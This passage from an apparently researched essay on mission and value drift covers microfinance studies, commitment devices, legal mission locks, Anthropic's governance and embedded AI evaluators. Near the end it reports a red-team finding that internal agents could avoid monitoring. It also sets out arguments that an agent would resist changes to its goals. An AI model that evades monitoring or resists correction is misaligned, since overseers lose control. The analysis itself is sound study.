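Whether these changes count as drift depends partly on the definition. Grimes and colleagues define drift by what outsiders perceive. OpenAI has drifted by that standard, since former supporters and employees have said so publicly. The TVA of the 1940s would hardly count, because Lilienthal's account of it convinced most of the public, even though Selznick found that its farm policy had come to serve opposing interests. This definition makes drift easy to detect, but it also means a company could end its drift through better publicity. Comparing an organization's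 conduct with its founders' standards is more useful to an overseer who worries about what an AI system will do, although founders can disagree, as Musk and Altman do.

### What a case history can and cannot show

Scholars chose these organizations because something in them had changed or gone wrong, so the cases are useful for learning how drift happens but almost useless for estimating how often it does. Suppose historians wrote about ten charities out of a thousand because those ten had abandoned their missions. The ten histories would read the same whether the other 990 had all kept their missions or nearly all abandoned them.

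In hindsight, each decision to accept a damaged O-ring before the *Challenger* accident looks like a step towards disaster. But the shuttle also flew with many other known faults that engineers had judged acceptable and that never caused an accident. An estimate of how dangerous such judgments are would have to count those as well.

A case in which the expected drift did not happen can be more informative. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union. Michels's iron law implied that a few permanent leaders would control it. Instead, two organized parties within the union competed for office, and members regularly voted the leaders out. This single exception is enough to refute the law. It also suggests that a rival group inside an organization may protect it from drift if the group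 has the means and the motive to expose the leaders' failings. But Lipset and his colleagues considered the union a rare exception, so this case, like the others, is little help in estimating how common drift is. For that, researchers need many organizations not selected for having drifted, and the largest such samples come from small lenders to the poor.

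## Statistical studies of mission drift in microfinance

Microfinance institutions make small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away. They offer the best statistical test of mission drift because many began with a similar aim of serving the poor, and many report the same measures every year. Some have also changed from charities into companies, so researchers can compare their lending before and after the change.

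Worry about mission drift goes back to 1992, when PRODEM, a Bolivian charity, turned its lending business into a shareholder-owned bank. It grew when Banco Compartamos, a Mexican lender that had also started as a charity, sold shares to the public and a handful of people made about $450 million. Muhammad Yunus, the founder of Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, has argued that better-off customers crowd out poorer ones in any credit scheme. On this view, drift is a form of goal displacement, in which profit replaces helping the poor. Others expected profit-seeking to make lenders more efficient and so able to reach more poor people.

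Researchers seldom know how poor a lender's customers are, so they usually estimate it from the lender's average loan size, often divided by national income per person. Poor people tend to ask for small loans, and lenders keep those loans small to limit their losses if borrowers can't repay. A rising average therefore suggests a move towards better-off customers. The other common measure is the share of borrowers who are women, because many lenders were set up partly to help women, who are often among the poorest people in the countries where these lenders work.

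### The industry as a whole

In *Microfinance mission drift?*, Mersland and Strøm (2010) used rating agencies' data on 379 lenders in 74 countries from 1998 to 2008. The average loan did not grow, although average income in developing countries nearly doubled. Older lenders did not make larger loans than younger ones. Lending to groups and in rural areas, both signs of a focus on the poor, became more common. The one sign of drift was that fewer lenders reported a preference for women.

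A steady average can hide changes in individual lenders, just as it can hide changes in individual people in surveys of values. Mersland and Strøm acknowledge that lenders with small loans may have entered the sample late, which would have held the average loan size down even if other lenders were drifting toward larger loans.

They also examined why a lender might make larger loans, starting from a standard model of a bank's profits. If we leave out deposits and the risk of default, the model reduces to this:

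average loan = (profit per customer + cost per customer) ÷ margin

The margin is the difference between the interest rate the lender charges and the rate at which it could borrow. Suppose the margin is 20% and each customer costs $40 a year to serve. To make a profit of $10 per customer, the lender needs an average loan of $250. To make $20, it needs an average loan of $300, or $250 if it can cut the cost per customer to $30.

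The data fitted this model. The average loan was 0.54 standard deviations larger when profit per customer was one standard deviation higher, and 0.85 larger when costs were one standard deviation higher. (The paper reports these as 54% and 85%, but it had rescaled every variable to a standard deviation of 1.) Mersland and Strøm conclude that pressure for profit pushes lenders towards larger loans, but that falling costs can cancel out this effect. Larger loans also bring in more profit per customer, so loan size could be driving profit instead. They tried to allow for this by using the previous year's figures and national economic conditions to isolate the effect of profit and cost, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

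Later research also found little drift across the industry. *An analysis of the mission drift in microfinance* (Quayes, 2021) studied 1,591 lenders over 16 years and found that lending to the poor generally increased, while lending to women did not fall. *Do social enterprises walk the talk?* (Mersland, Nyarko and Szafarz, 2019) found that lenders' practices largely matched their mission statements. For example, women made up 80.5% of customers at lenders whose statements focused on women. But a match at one date is weak evidence against drift, because a lender that has drifted may have rewritten its mission statement to match its new practices.

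### Lenders that became companies

Industry-wide averages don't show much about what happens when a lender's owners and incentives change. The working paper *Institutional transformation and mission drift in microfinance* (Wagenaar, 2012) studies this directly, using data on 1,558 lenders in 102 countries from 1996 to 2010. Of these lenders, 43 changed from non-profit to for-profit.

After these lenders became for-profit, their average loans were about 24% larger relative to national income. Compared with non-profits in general, including those that never converted, the increase was about 26%. Both percentages depend on the assumption that Wagenaar analyzed the logarithm of loan size. The paper does not state this, but its coefficients would otherwise imply negative loan sizes. Another 16 lenders changed their legal form but stayed non-profit, and their loans did not grow significantly. This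 suggests that for-profit status matters more than reorganizing itself, though the sample is small.

The evidence about women is weaker. Their share of borrowers fell by 2.9 percentage points after lenders changed legal form, but that is only 1.8 times the standard error, so it could be due to chance. In this before-and-after comparison, the fall was also not clearly larger among the lenders that became for-profit. Even if the share did fall, a growing lender may still serve more women than before.

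*From NGOs to Banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2017) followed 66 lenders that had changed from charities into shareholder-owned companies. The table gives averages from an earlier version, circulated in 2016.

| | Before conversion | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Average loan | $566 | $1,368 |
| Average loan as a share of national income per person | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Income from loans, as a share of loans outstanding | 39.5% | 33.6% |
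| Operating costs, as a share of loans outstanding | 31.1% | 21.8% |
| Savers per lender | 8,241 | 53,117 |

The average loan rose by about 70% relative to national income, much more than in Wagenaar's study, which adjusted for the lenders' growing age and size. The 70% figure is an unadjusted comparison of loans before and after conversion. Loans had already been growing modestly before conversion, but they jumped in the year of conversion and the year after.

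Conversion also seems to have benefited customers in some ways. Many gained a safe place to save, which most countries do not allow charities to offer. Interest rates also fell by 5.9 points, and D’Espallier and colleagues attribute 3.9 points of that fall to conversion. Their estimate is uncertain, since their alternative models give figures from 0.1 to 7.1 points. Larger loans are cheaper to administer per dollar lent, so the lower rates may have gone mainly to new, better-off customers.

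The largest study, *Impact of the Increasing Adoption of a Commercial Approach on Microfinance Institutions*, compared for-profit and non-profit lenders using data on 2,102 lenders in 114 countries from 2002 to 2016. The average loan equaled a full year's national income per person at for-profit lenders and 0.64 of a year's at non-profits. For-profit lenders also had more borrowers, but they were not clearly more profitable once the analysis allowed for other differences. In the main statistical model, the gap in loan size is 1.38 years' income, which is hard to believe because it is nearly four times the gap in the raw averages. The estimate is also significant only at the 10% level.

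The paper interprets the larger loans as mission drift. But in Wagenaar's data, most for-profit lenders had not changed status during the years covered, and a bank that has served better-off customers since it opened has not drifted. Studies that follow the same lenders through a conversion are better evidence, though much smaller.

### Whether conversion causes the change

Lenders that convert usually choose to do so. If a lender's managers already want better-off customers, they may convert it to raise money for larger loans. In that case, the lender's aims changed first and led to the conversion.

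Comparing each lender with its own past controls for differences that never change, such as its country, but not for a change in the managers' aims shortly before conversion. Conversion can also take years. K-Rep, a Kenyan lender, decided to convert in 1994 and received its banking license in 1999. The jump in loan size around the date of conversion could therefore have come from new owners who pushed for larger loans, or from managers who already wanted to make larger loans but had to wait for the money.

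D'Espallier and colleagues did not compare converted lenders with a control group of similar lenders that had not converted. They cite two studies that made this comparison, one with 25 pairs of lenders and one with 68, and in both the converted lenders made larger loans. However, researchers can match lenders only on what they can observe, and D'Espallier and colleagues suggest that the decision to convert may itself be what distinguishes the two groups. A better test would use lenders that had little choice about converting, such as some fast-growing lenders that regulators pushed to convert, but none of these studies analyzes them separately.

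Even if conversion causes larger loans, the desire for profit may not be the reason. All but five of the 66 lenders were regulated, and Wagenaar had no data on when lenders came under supervision. She cites an earlier study in which lenders that faced on-site inspections made larger loans and had a smaller share of women borrowers, perhaps because they had to cover the cost of supervision. Such a lender might only be trying to avoid a loss. New owners, funding sources and regulators tend to arrive together, so the studies show when drift is more likely but not which of these changes is responsible.

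### What a larger average loan can mean

All these studies rely on average loan size, and Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011), in *On mission drift in microfinance institutions*, argue that it cannot separate drift from two innocent explanations. A lender may add better-off customers and use the profit from them to subsidize loans to the poor. Or it may offer larger loans to existing customers who have repaid earlier ones. In an invented example, a lender starts with 100 loans of $100 each:

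| What the lender does next | Loans of $100 | Larger loans | Average loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds better-off customers to subsidize the poor | 100 | 20 of $600 | $183 |
| Drops half its poor customers and adds better-off ones | 50 | 10 of $600 | $183 |
| Lends more to the same customers as they repay | 0 | 100 of $183 | $183 |

Only the lender in the second row has abandoned poor customers, but the average loan is the same in all three rows. The median would not help much, since it is $100 in both of the first two. Mersland and Strøm suggest looking at the average loan to new customers. This would distinguish the third row, which has no new customers, but would not separate the first two, where every new customer borrows $600. A researcher would have to count the poor customers to tell those two apart, which requires records that lenders seldom publish.

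Average loan size can also miss real drift because, as Armendáriz and Szafarz point out, it ignores interest rates. In 2007 the average loan at Compartamos was $450. Six of the world's ten largest microfinance lenders did not name poverty reduction as their main mission, and their average loan was more than twice that. Yet Compartamos's income from loans was about 68% of the amount it had lent. A lender that charged poor people very high rates on small loans would look faithful to its mission by this measure. Lenders also advertise their small average loans as proof that they reach the poor, which gives them a reason to keep the figure low whatever else they do.

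Overseers of an AI system would face a similar problem if they tracked a single figure, such as how often it refuses requests. A rise could mean that the system has become more cautious, or that more people are asking it for dangerous things.

Armendáriz and Szafarz also use a simple model to show that a lender can leave the poor without any change in what it values. The lender has a fixed budget and wants to reach as many people as possible, but it gives a better-off customer less weight than a poor one. Poor customers need more of its staff's time. In simplified form, the lender switches entirely to better-off customers when

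cost of a better-off customer ÷ cost of a poor customer < weight given to a better-off customer

Suppose a lender has a budget of $12,000, that serving a poor customer costs $150 and serving a better-off one costs $120, and that the lender counts a better-off customer as half a poor one. It can serve 80 poor customers or 100 better-off ones, who count as 50, so it serves the poor. If the cost of serving a poor customer rises to $250, it can serve only 48 of them, so it switches to better-off customers, even though the weight it gives each group has not changed.

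This is mission drift by the usual standard in microfinance, but it is not value drift. *When Pro-Poor Microcredit Institutions Favor Richer Borrowers* (2021), a theoretical paper, reaches a similar result. In its model, the lender and its funder both want to help the poor, but the lender may still lend more to wealthier people because the funder cannot see how hard the lender works to find good projects.

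### How common drift is

In *The Relationship Between Microfinance Mission Drift and Financial Returns to Stakeholders*, Serrano-Cinca, Fuertes-Callén and Cuéllar-Fernández (2022) review this research and conclude that some lenders have abandoned their mission, but they doubt that the problem affects the whole industry. The figures support this but cannot provide a precise rate.

Few microfinance charities convert to for-profit status. In Wagenaar's data, 43 of 631 (about 7%) did. But the average lender appears in the data for fewer than six years, so the share that eventually convert must be higher. Converted lenders tend to be large. According to D'Espallier and colleagues, they served almost a quarter of the world's microfinance borrowers by 2010. So drift can affect many customers even if it is rare among organizations. Similarly, if a few AI systems served most users, value drift could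 be rare among systems and still affect many people.

Lenders may also drift slowly without converting. In Wagenaar's full sample, a lender's average loan grew by about 2% for each year of its age, after controlling for its size and for national income per person. Mersland and Strøm found a similar increase in one of their statistical models, but not in their simple averages. Over 20 years, growth of 2% a year would make loans almost 50% larger. But loans would also grow if lenders kept their customers and trusted them with larger loans, so the increase may not be drift.

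The samples probably make the industry look somewhat more faithful to its mission than it is. Lenders pay for ratings mainly to attract outside funding, and the database behind the two largest studies relies on lenders to report their own figures. A lender that had given up on the poor would have less reason to take part. The largest study's data end in 2016, so they cannot show whether drift has become more common since.

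## Commitment devices for people and legal safeguards for missions

The law barred the microfinance charities from paying profits to owners, yet dozens of them moved their lending into companies that could do so. Such a ban is one kind of mission lock, a legal or ownership arrangement meant to stop later managers or owners from changing an organization's purpose. The counterpart for people is a commitment device, an arrangement made now that restricts or penalizes one's own later choices. There is little direct evidence that either prevents drift, but the more successful ones mostly rely on someone other than the person or organization they bind to enforce them.

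### Ulysses contracts

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast, plug their ears with wax, and tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go. In a Ulysses contract, a person likewise arranges for others to ignore what he says later.

Some people with bipolar disorder sign documents while they are well, asking doctors to treat them in a future episode even if they refuse at the time. Dutch law has recognized these documents since 2008. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analyzed comments from 565 people with the disorder in a British survey and found that 82% favored the idea, mostly because their thinking became distorted when they were ill.

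These people have been ill and recovered, so they know from experience which state to trust. People whose values drift rarely return to their old values, so they usually can't make that comparison. An example in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is closer to value drift. A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates in a few years and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, then makes her promise to refuse if he asks.

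If he does ask, his wife has to judge whether he has lost his ideals or learned something, for instance that moneylenders would take the land from the peasants within a year. His younger self might have accepted that as a reason to wait, but the promise makes no exception for it.

### Deposits that smokers lose if they fail

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a test of a commitment device in the Philippines. A bank offered randomly chosen smokers a savings account. Those who opened one deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed.

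Only 11% of the smokers who were offered the account accepted. The pass rate among everyone who got the offer, including those who refused, was 3 percentage points higher than in the control group. If the offer made no difference to people who refused it, the account raised the chance of passing by about 27 percentage points among those who opened one (3 ÷ 0.11). The effect persisted in surprise tests at twelve months, after the deposits had been returned or lost.

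Halpern, French and colleagues (2015) ran a trial of programs to help people quit smoking, with 2,538 participants in the United States. When smokers had to deposit $150 of their own money, 14% agreed to take part, compared with 90% when the program only paid rewards. After six months, 10% of the smokers offered the deposit program had quit, compared with 16% of those offered rewards. Deposits seemed to work better for people who would have accepted either program, but too few people accepted them to produce a higher quit rate overall.

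People can also choose the wrong commitment. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2020) describes an experiment in which savers in the Philippines chose their own payment plan and the penalty for breaking it. Of those who signed up, 55% broke the plan and paid the penalty.

All three experiments dealt mainly with temptation. A smoker who lapses usually still wishes she had quit, so her earlier and later selves want the same thing. After value drift, she would no longer want to quit, and would treat the lost deposit as a price worth paying if she cared more about something else. People also won't give up anything to prevent drift unless they expect it, and they tend to expect little change in themselves.

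### Pledges to give

Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others, provides some data on commitments meant to last for decades. Members of Giving What We Can, an organization founded in 2009, pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities for the rest of their working lives. The pledge has no legal force, and members can resign.

Savoie (2018), in *Empirical data on value drift*, listed 38 people he had known in the effective altruism movement in 2013. Sixteen had been devoting about half of their money or time to it, and 22 about a tenth. By his count, roughly half had left or cut back five years later. *How Long Do EAs Stay in EA?* (Hurford, 2019) used the movement's surveys, which had about 2,600 respondents in 2018, and estimated that around 60% of people stay for at least four or five years, which would mean losing about 11%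 a year. Some of the apparent losses may be people who stopped answering surveys.

Giving What We Can's evaluation of its work from 2020 to 2022 was more encouraging. Fewer pledgers recorded donations as the years passed, but those who did gave more, which roughly made up for the loss. Rising incomes could explain the larger donations, since many pledgers join as students or early in their careers.

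Some effective altruists have pointed out that leaving a movement is a poor measure of value drift. A donor may stop giving because she has taken a pay cut to work for a charity, or because she always planned to give most of her money early. Another may join a group devoted to one cause and lose touch with the wider movement. Conversely, a donor who no longer cares may keep giving through a standing order from her bank account.

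In the Dutch panel, about three-quarters of the people in the upper half on a value were probably still there twelve years later, which gives a rough sense of how large this problem is. If altruistic values last about as well among effective altruists, value change alone would probably not make 40% of them leave in five years. The comparison is loose because the movement requires an unusually strong commitment, so a member's altruism could weaken enough to make her leave and still be above average.

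People who are more involved in the movement drop out less, and many members take this as a reason to make friends there. But this may be because the people who fit in best are likely both to become involved and to stay. Nobody has randomly assigned people to pledge or not, so it is unclear whether pledging keeps people's values from changing.

### Legal devices for organizations

An organization can make its promises legally binding. How well this protects its mission depends on who can sue over a breach and who can change the promises.

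| Device | Who can enforce it | Who can amend or remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on distributing profit (American charities) | State attorneys general and the tax authority. Donors and the people a charity serves usually cannot sue. | The board can often change the purpose, but existing assets must generally stay in charitable use, and some changes need a court. |
| Asset lock (British community interest companies) | A government regulator | Members cannot remove it. The company can close, or become a charity or another locked body. |
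| Benefit corporation (Delaware) | Shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or a smaller stake in large listed companies | The board and a majority of the shareholders' votes, unless the company's charter demands more |
| Golden share | Whoever holds the share | Usually nobody without the holder's consent |
| Foundation ownership (Denmark) | The foundation's board, under a state authority's supervision | The foundation's board, with that authority's approval |

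The ban on distributing profit removes one motive for drift, but a charity's managers can still pursue salaries, growth or prestige. Enforcement is also limited. In a 2016 report, researchers at Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute counted about 355 full-time staff overseeing charities across all US states. The detailed conditions that two attorneys general set for OpenAI are unusual.

An asset lock restricts what an organization can do with its property. A British community interest company can pay out at most 35% of its distributable profits as dividends, and if it closes, it must pass any remaining assets to another asset-locked body. Its founders cannot sell it and keep the money, as a handful of people did with Compartamos.

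Benefit corporation status is a weaker safeguard, because the public cannot sue if directors neglect their duty to the company's public purpose. Only shareholders can enforce that duty, and they might want more profit. They can also vote to give up the status, which in Delaware originally took a two-thirds vote but since 2020 has taken only a simple majority.

It is hard to find good figures on how many benefit corporations give up their status, and having the status is weak evidence of how a company behaves. Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, found that fewer than 10% of the early benefit corporations he checked had met their legal duty to report on their public benefit. In 2020 Danone, a French food company, adopted a similar status with more than 99% of shareholders' votes. Less than a year later, under pressure from investment funds, its board removed the chief executive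 who had championed the change. Danone kept the status, so a count of companies that gave it up would miss this episode.

A golden share carries a veto over a few named decisions. The German search engine Ecosia, which spends its profits on planting trees, gave one to the Purpose Foundation in 2018 so that nobody could sell the company or take out its profits. The foundation doesn't run the business and has no financial reason to agree to a sale. But the veto can't prevent drift that involves no sale, such as a gradual fall in how much Ecosia spends on trees.

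Foundation ownership goes further. A founder gives a controlling stake in a company to a foundation, which has no owners of its own. The drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg are both controlled this way. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) compared foundation-owned Danish companies with others and found that they changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Supporters often cite a Danish estimate that about 60% of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, compared with about 10% of others.

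Founders tend to give foundations companies that have already succeeded, so some of this advantage probably existed beforehand. An organization can also survive without keeping to its mission. Michels thought the German socialists' party had become an end in itself, and an organization like that should be good at surviving. The Danish findings are decent evidence that a founder can lock in who owns a company for a very long time, but much weaker evidence that he can lock in what it tries to do.

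### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, combines several of these devices. It is a Delaware benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before its shares went on sale to the public, describes how the company divides votes among five classes of stock.

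| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | At most 49.9% of the vote on general matters |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the board |
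| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Anthropic's trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They choose four of the seven directors, and the founders' share decides the election of the other three. Outside investors would therefore lose even if they all voted to replace the board with people who would put profit first. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic also can't dilute the founders' share by issuing more stock. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company.

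The trust's share has no expiry date. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board will divide into three groups with overlapping three-year terms once the founders' share lapses. Overlapping terms are an old defense against hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace all the directors in one year.

People have disputed for years who can overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, partly because the company did not publish the trust's governing agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique on the blog AI Lab Watch, complained that stockholders could apparently override or abolish the trust on terms outsiders could not check. In June 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) still reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove the directors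 it had chosen. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the company's charter did not give investors this power, because converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent. Any power to dissolve the trust therefore had to be in the unpublished agreement.

The October filing moved power towards the people who run the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) adds that the structure is very hard to change because several parties would have to agree. On these readings, outside investors could no longer undo the safeguard alone, but insiders acting together could.

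Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and that being able to change the arrangements will "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and stresses that the trustees are independent of managers and investors.

Critics doubt how much of a check the trust is. The founders helped select the first trustees, and the trustees now elect their own successors, so a change of outlook within the trust could perpetuate itself. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule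 requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The current four are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

The structure offers less protection if the founders themselves drift. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but they still have a financial stake. By Lichtenberg's figures, each owns about 1.4% of the company, so the fifth of those shares that each keeps would be worth about $4 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected. The trust was already in place when Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The structure fixes who chooses the directors, but not any particular safety policy.

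Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School have nearly the opposite worry. They studied for-profit companies whose mission guardians could override investors and, as Gioino reports, found only three: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to an independent board to protect its social mission. In 2021 that board refused to renew the license of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the partner permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls, so the board's refusal led to the outcome it was meant to prevent. At OpenAI, most of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 left the board within days, and he returned as chief executive.

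Fried thinks guardians do better when others can remove them, because they will then avoid pushing too far. He made that argument when investors held this power at Anthropic. Critics of the trust see the same power as the reason it might fail. Both could be right, since a guardian that owners can dismiss will survive small conflicts but give way in large ones. The trust exists for the large ones, such as whether to give up billions in revenue over a safety concern. The evidence comes from three companies, one of them untested, so nobody can say how the trust would behave in such a conflict.

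In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares the structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with the companies' actions, and concludes that structure alone does not make them live up to their missions and that such structures cannot withstand financial pressure. That is a reasonable reading of the record so far, though a company without any of these structures might have drifted further.

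### Evaluators inside AI companies

Restrictions on ownership do little to reveal drift. Anthropic reports on its progress every year, but its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) uses the company's own definition of success and ends with comments from the trust. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outsiders examine them directly.

Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, now had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently,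 though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Earlier work suggests that such access is useful. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes a three-week test in which two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found several ways for OpenAI's internal AI agents to avoid the company's monitoring. METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from its models was low. Material missing from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

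METR and the others have less power than bank examiners, however. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and their agency can fine it or restrict its business. METR and the others work under agreements that a company that drifted could decline to renew. They also cannot stop a release. They can publish what they find, but this helps only if customers, lawmakers or the company's own staff act on it.

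### Insiders and outsiders as enforcers

Insiders usually know first when something has gone wrong, as Roger Boisjoly did at Morton Thiokol. But they work under the same pressures that cause drift, and the people who choose them may be drifting too. The founders' share at Anthropic depends entirely on insiders. The trust is partly outside the company, though it has no supervisor with a public duty like the Danish authority's.

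Outsiders are less likely to drift along with the organization, but they often know little about it and have aims of their own. A charitable trust that funds a school for poor children controls the chocolate maker Hershey. In 2002 the trust tried to sell the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to protect local interests, and the trustees abandoned the sale. Klick and Sitkoff (2008) estimated that stopping the sale cost Hershey's shareholders, the largest of which was the trust itself, about $2.7 billion.

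An enforcer needs both access and authority, but at AI companies different parties mostly hold them. The embedded evaluators have access but no authority, while attorneys general have authority over charities but little routine access. An enforcer with both would be a stronger safeguard than either. A system that tried to guard its own values would also need such an enforcer, as Ulysses needed his crew, because it could otherwise undo any constraint it had placed on itself.

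### The cost of a lock

A legal safeguard also preserves its makers' mistakes. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia merchant who died in 1831, left most of his fortune to found a boarding school for poor, white, male orphans. In 1957 the US Supreme Court ruled that the city board running the school could not turn away Black children. A local court then replaced the board with private trustees, who followed Girard's wishes and kept the school all white. It admitted its first Black students in 1968, 120 years after opening, when a federal court ordered it to.

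Founders can leave a way to correct such errors, but a drifted organization can use it too. A waiting period protects against panic and temptation, which pass, but it does little against drift, which lasts, so the organization will still want the change when the wait is over. Requiring the consent of an outsider who has not drifted in the same way is a more promising way to separate correction from drift. The outsider can ask whether the founders would have accepted the reasons for the change, a question Parfit's Russian told his wife not to consider.

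## Arguments about whether an agent would preserve its own values

Parfit's young Russian sees that he may lose his ideals and acts to prevent it. Some writers on AI argue that almost any capable agent would have a reason to do the same, whatever its values. If they are right, an AI system that started with good values would try to prevent drift, as would its overseers.

### The argument for goal preservation

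Goal preservation is an agent's acting to prevent changes to its present goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from the previous year, gives the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, perhaps at an arsonist's suggestion. It would then work against its original goal. An agent that saw this coming would resist, for the following reasons:

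1. The agent has goals about the future, not only about what it does today.
2. It compares possible futures by the goals it has now.
3. It expects its later self to pursue whatever goals that self then has.
4. A later self with different goals would do less for the present ones.
5. So the agent has a reason to prevent changes to its goals.

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill people. He would probably refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. He might be content as a killer, but he would judge that future by the values he has now.

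In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom limits the argument to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. An intelligent agent will often change its subgoals as it learns more. The argument also doesn't cover values that concern only the present. If someone's only aim is to tell the truth today, becoming a liar next year doesn't interfere with it.

Designers can also build an agent that doesn't judge the future by its present goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) describes a chess program that earns a reward between 0 and 1, depending on its moves and results. A bug lets it rewrite its own goal so that every outcome counts as a 1. Suppose it has been averaging 0.5. If it scores each future by the goal it will have at the time, it expects the rewrite to raise its score from 0.5 to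 1. If it scores both futures by its present goal, it expects the rewrite to lower its score from 0.5 to 0, because it would then have no reason to play.

Another faulty agent might use its present goal but fail to foresee how a change would affect its later behavior, and so change its goals by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless to its original goals, good or bad, only if the agent avoids both mistakes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent that avoids them has at least one best plan that leaves its goals unchanged. Everitt and colleagues show that essentially all of its best plans do so.

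An agent can sometimes serve its present goals better by changing them. Bostrom points out that an agent nobody trusts might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. Omohundro mentions an agent that comes to value revenge in order to deter attackers. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would rather give up some of its goals than be destroyed.

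*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* calls situations in which an agent has reason to change its own goals rare and artificial, but organizations often face similar ones. The Tennessee Valley Authority adopted some of its allies' aims because it needed their support to survive. An agent under enough pressure may therefore have a reason, based on its present goals, to accept goals that it now considers worse.

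The argument also assumes that the agent has a consistent set of goals to protect. Omohundro thinks capable agents will tend to develop one, because inconsistent goals waste resources. Suppose a woman prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If she pays $10 for each move to a city she prefers, three moves will bring her back to where she started, $30 poorer. But this gives her a strong reason to change her preferences only if she is likely to make those moves. Bostrom similarly argues that inconsistent beliefs do little harm if nobody is around to exploit them.

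### Why people often welcome change

People don't seem to behave as the argument predicts. They go to university, emigrate or join a religion, often knowing that this may change what they care about. Bostrom's example is someone who decides to have a child. She may not like children much, but she predicts that she will come to value her child for its own sake.

Perhaps people lack the kind of goals that the argument is about. Bostrom suggests that they often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what their values are. Their goals can also conflict, and people may be glad to lose one of them. Alternatively, the future parent may already want to become someone who cares deeply about another person. The change would then serve her present values, which is consistent with the argument.

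That last explanation is plausible for many parents. But if defenders of the argument assume that everyone who welcomes a change must have wanted to change all along, nothing people do could count as evidence against the argument. It then couldn't help predict which changes an agent will resist.

The best-supported explanation is that people don't foresee unwelcome changes. Yudkowsky and colleagues expect values to be stable only if the agent can correctly predict how a change will affect it, as Gandhi can with the pill. The students Molouki and colleagues followed expected to improve, even those who later declined. Someone who expects a new job to make her more generous has no reason to refuse it, even if it will actually make her greedy.

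### Wanting to keep one's values and being able to

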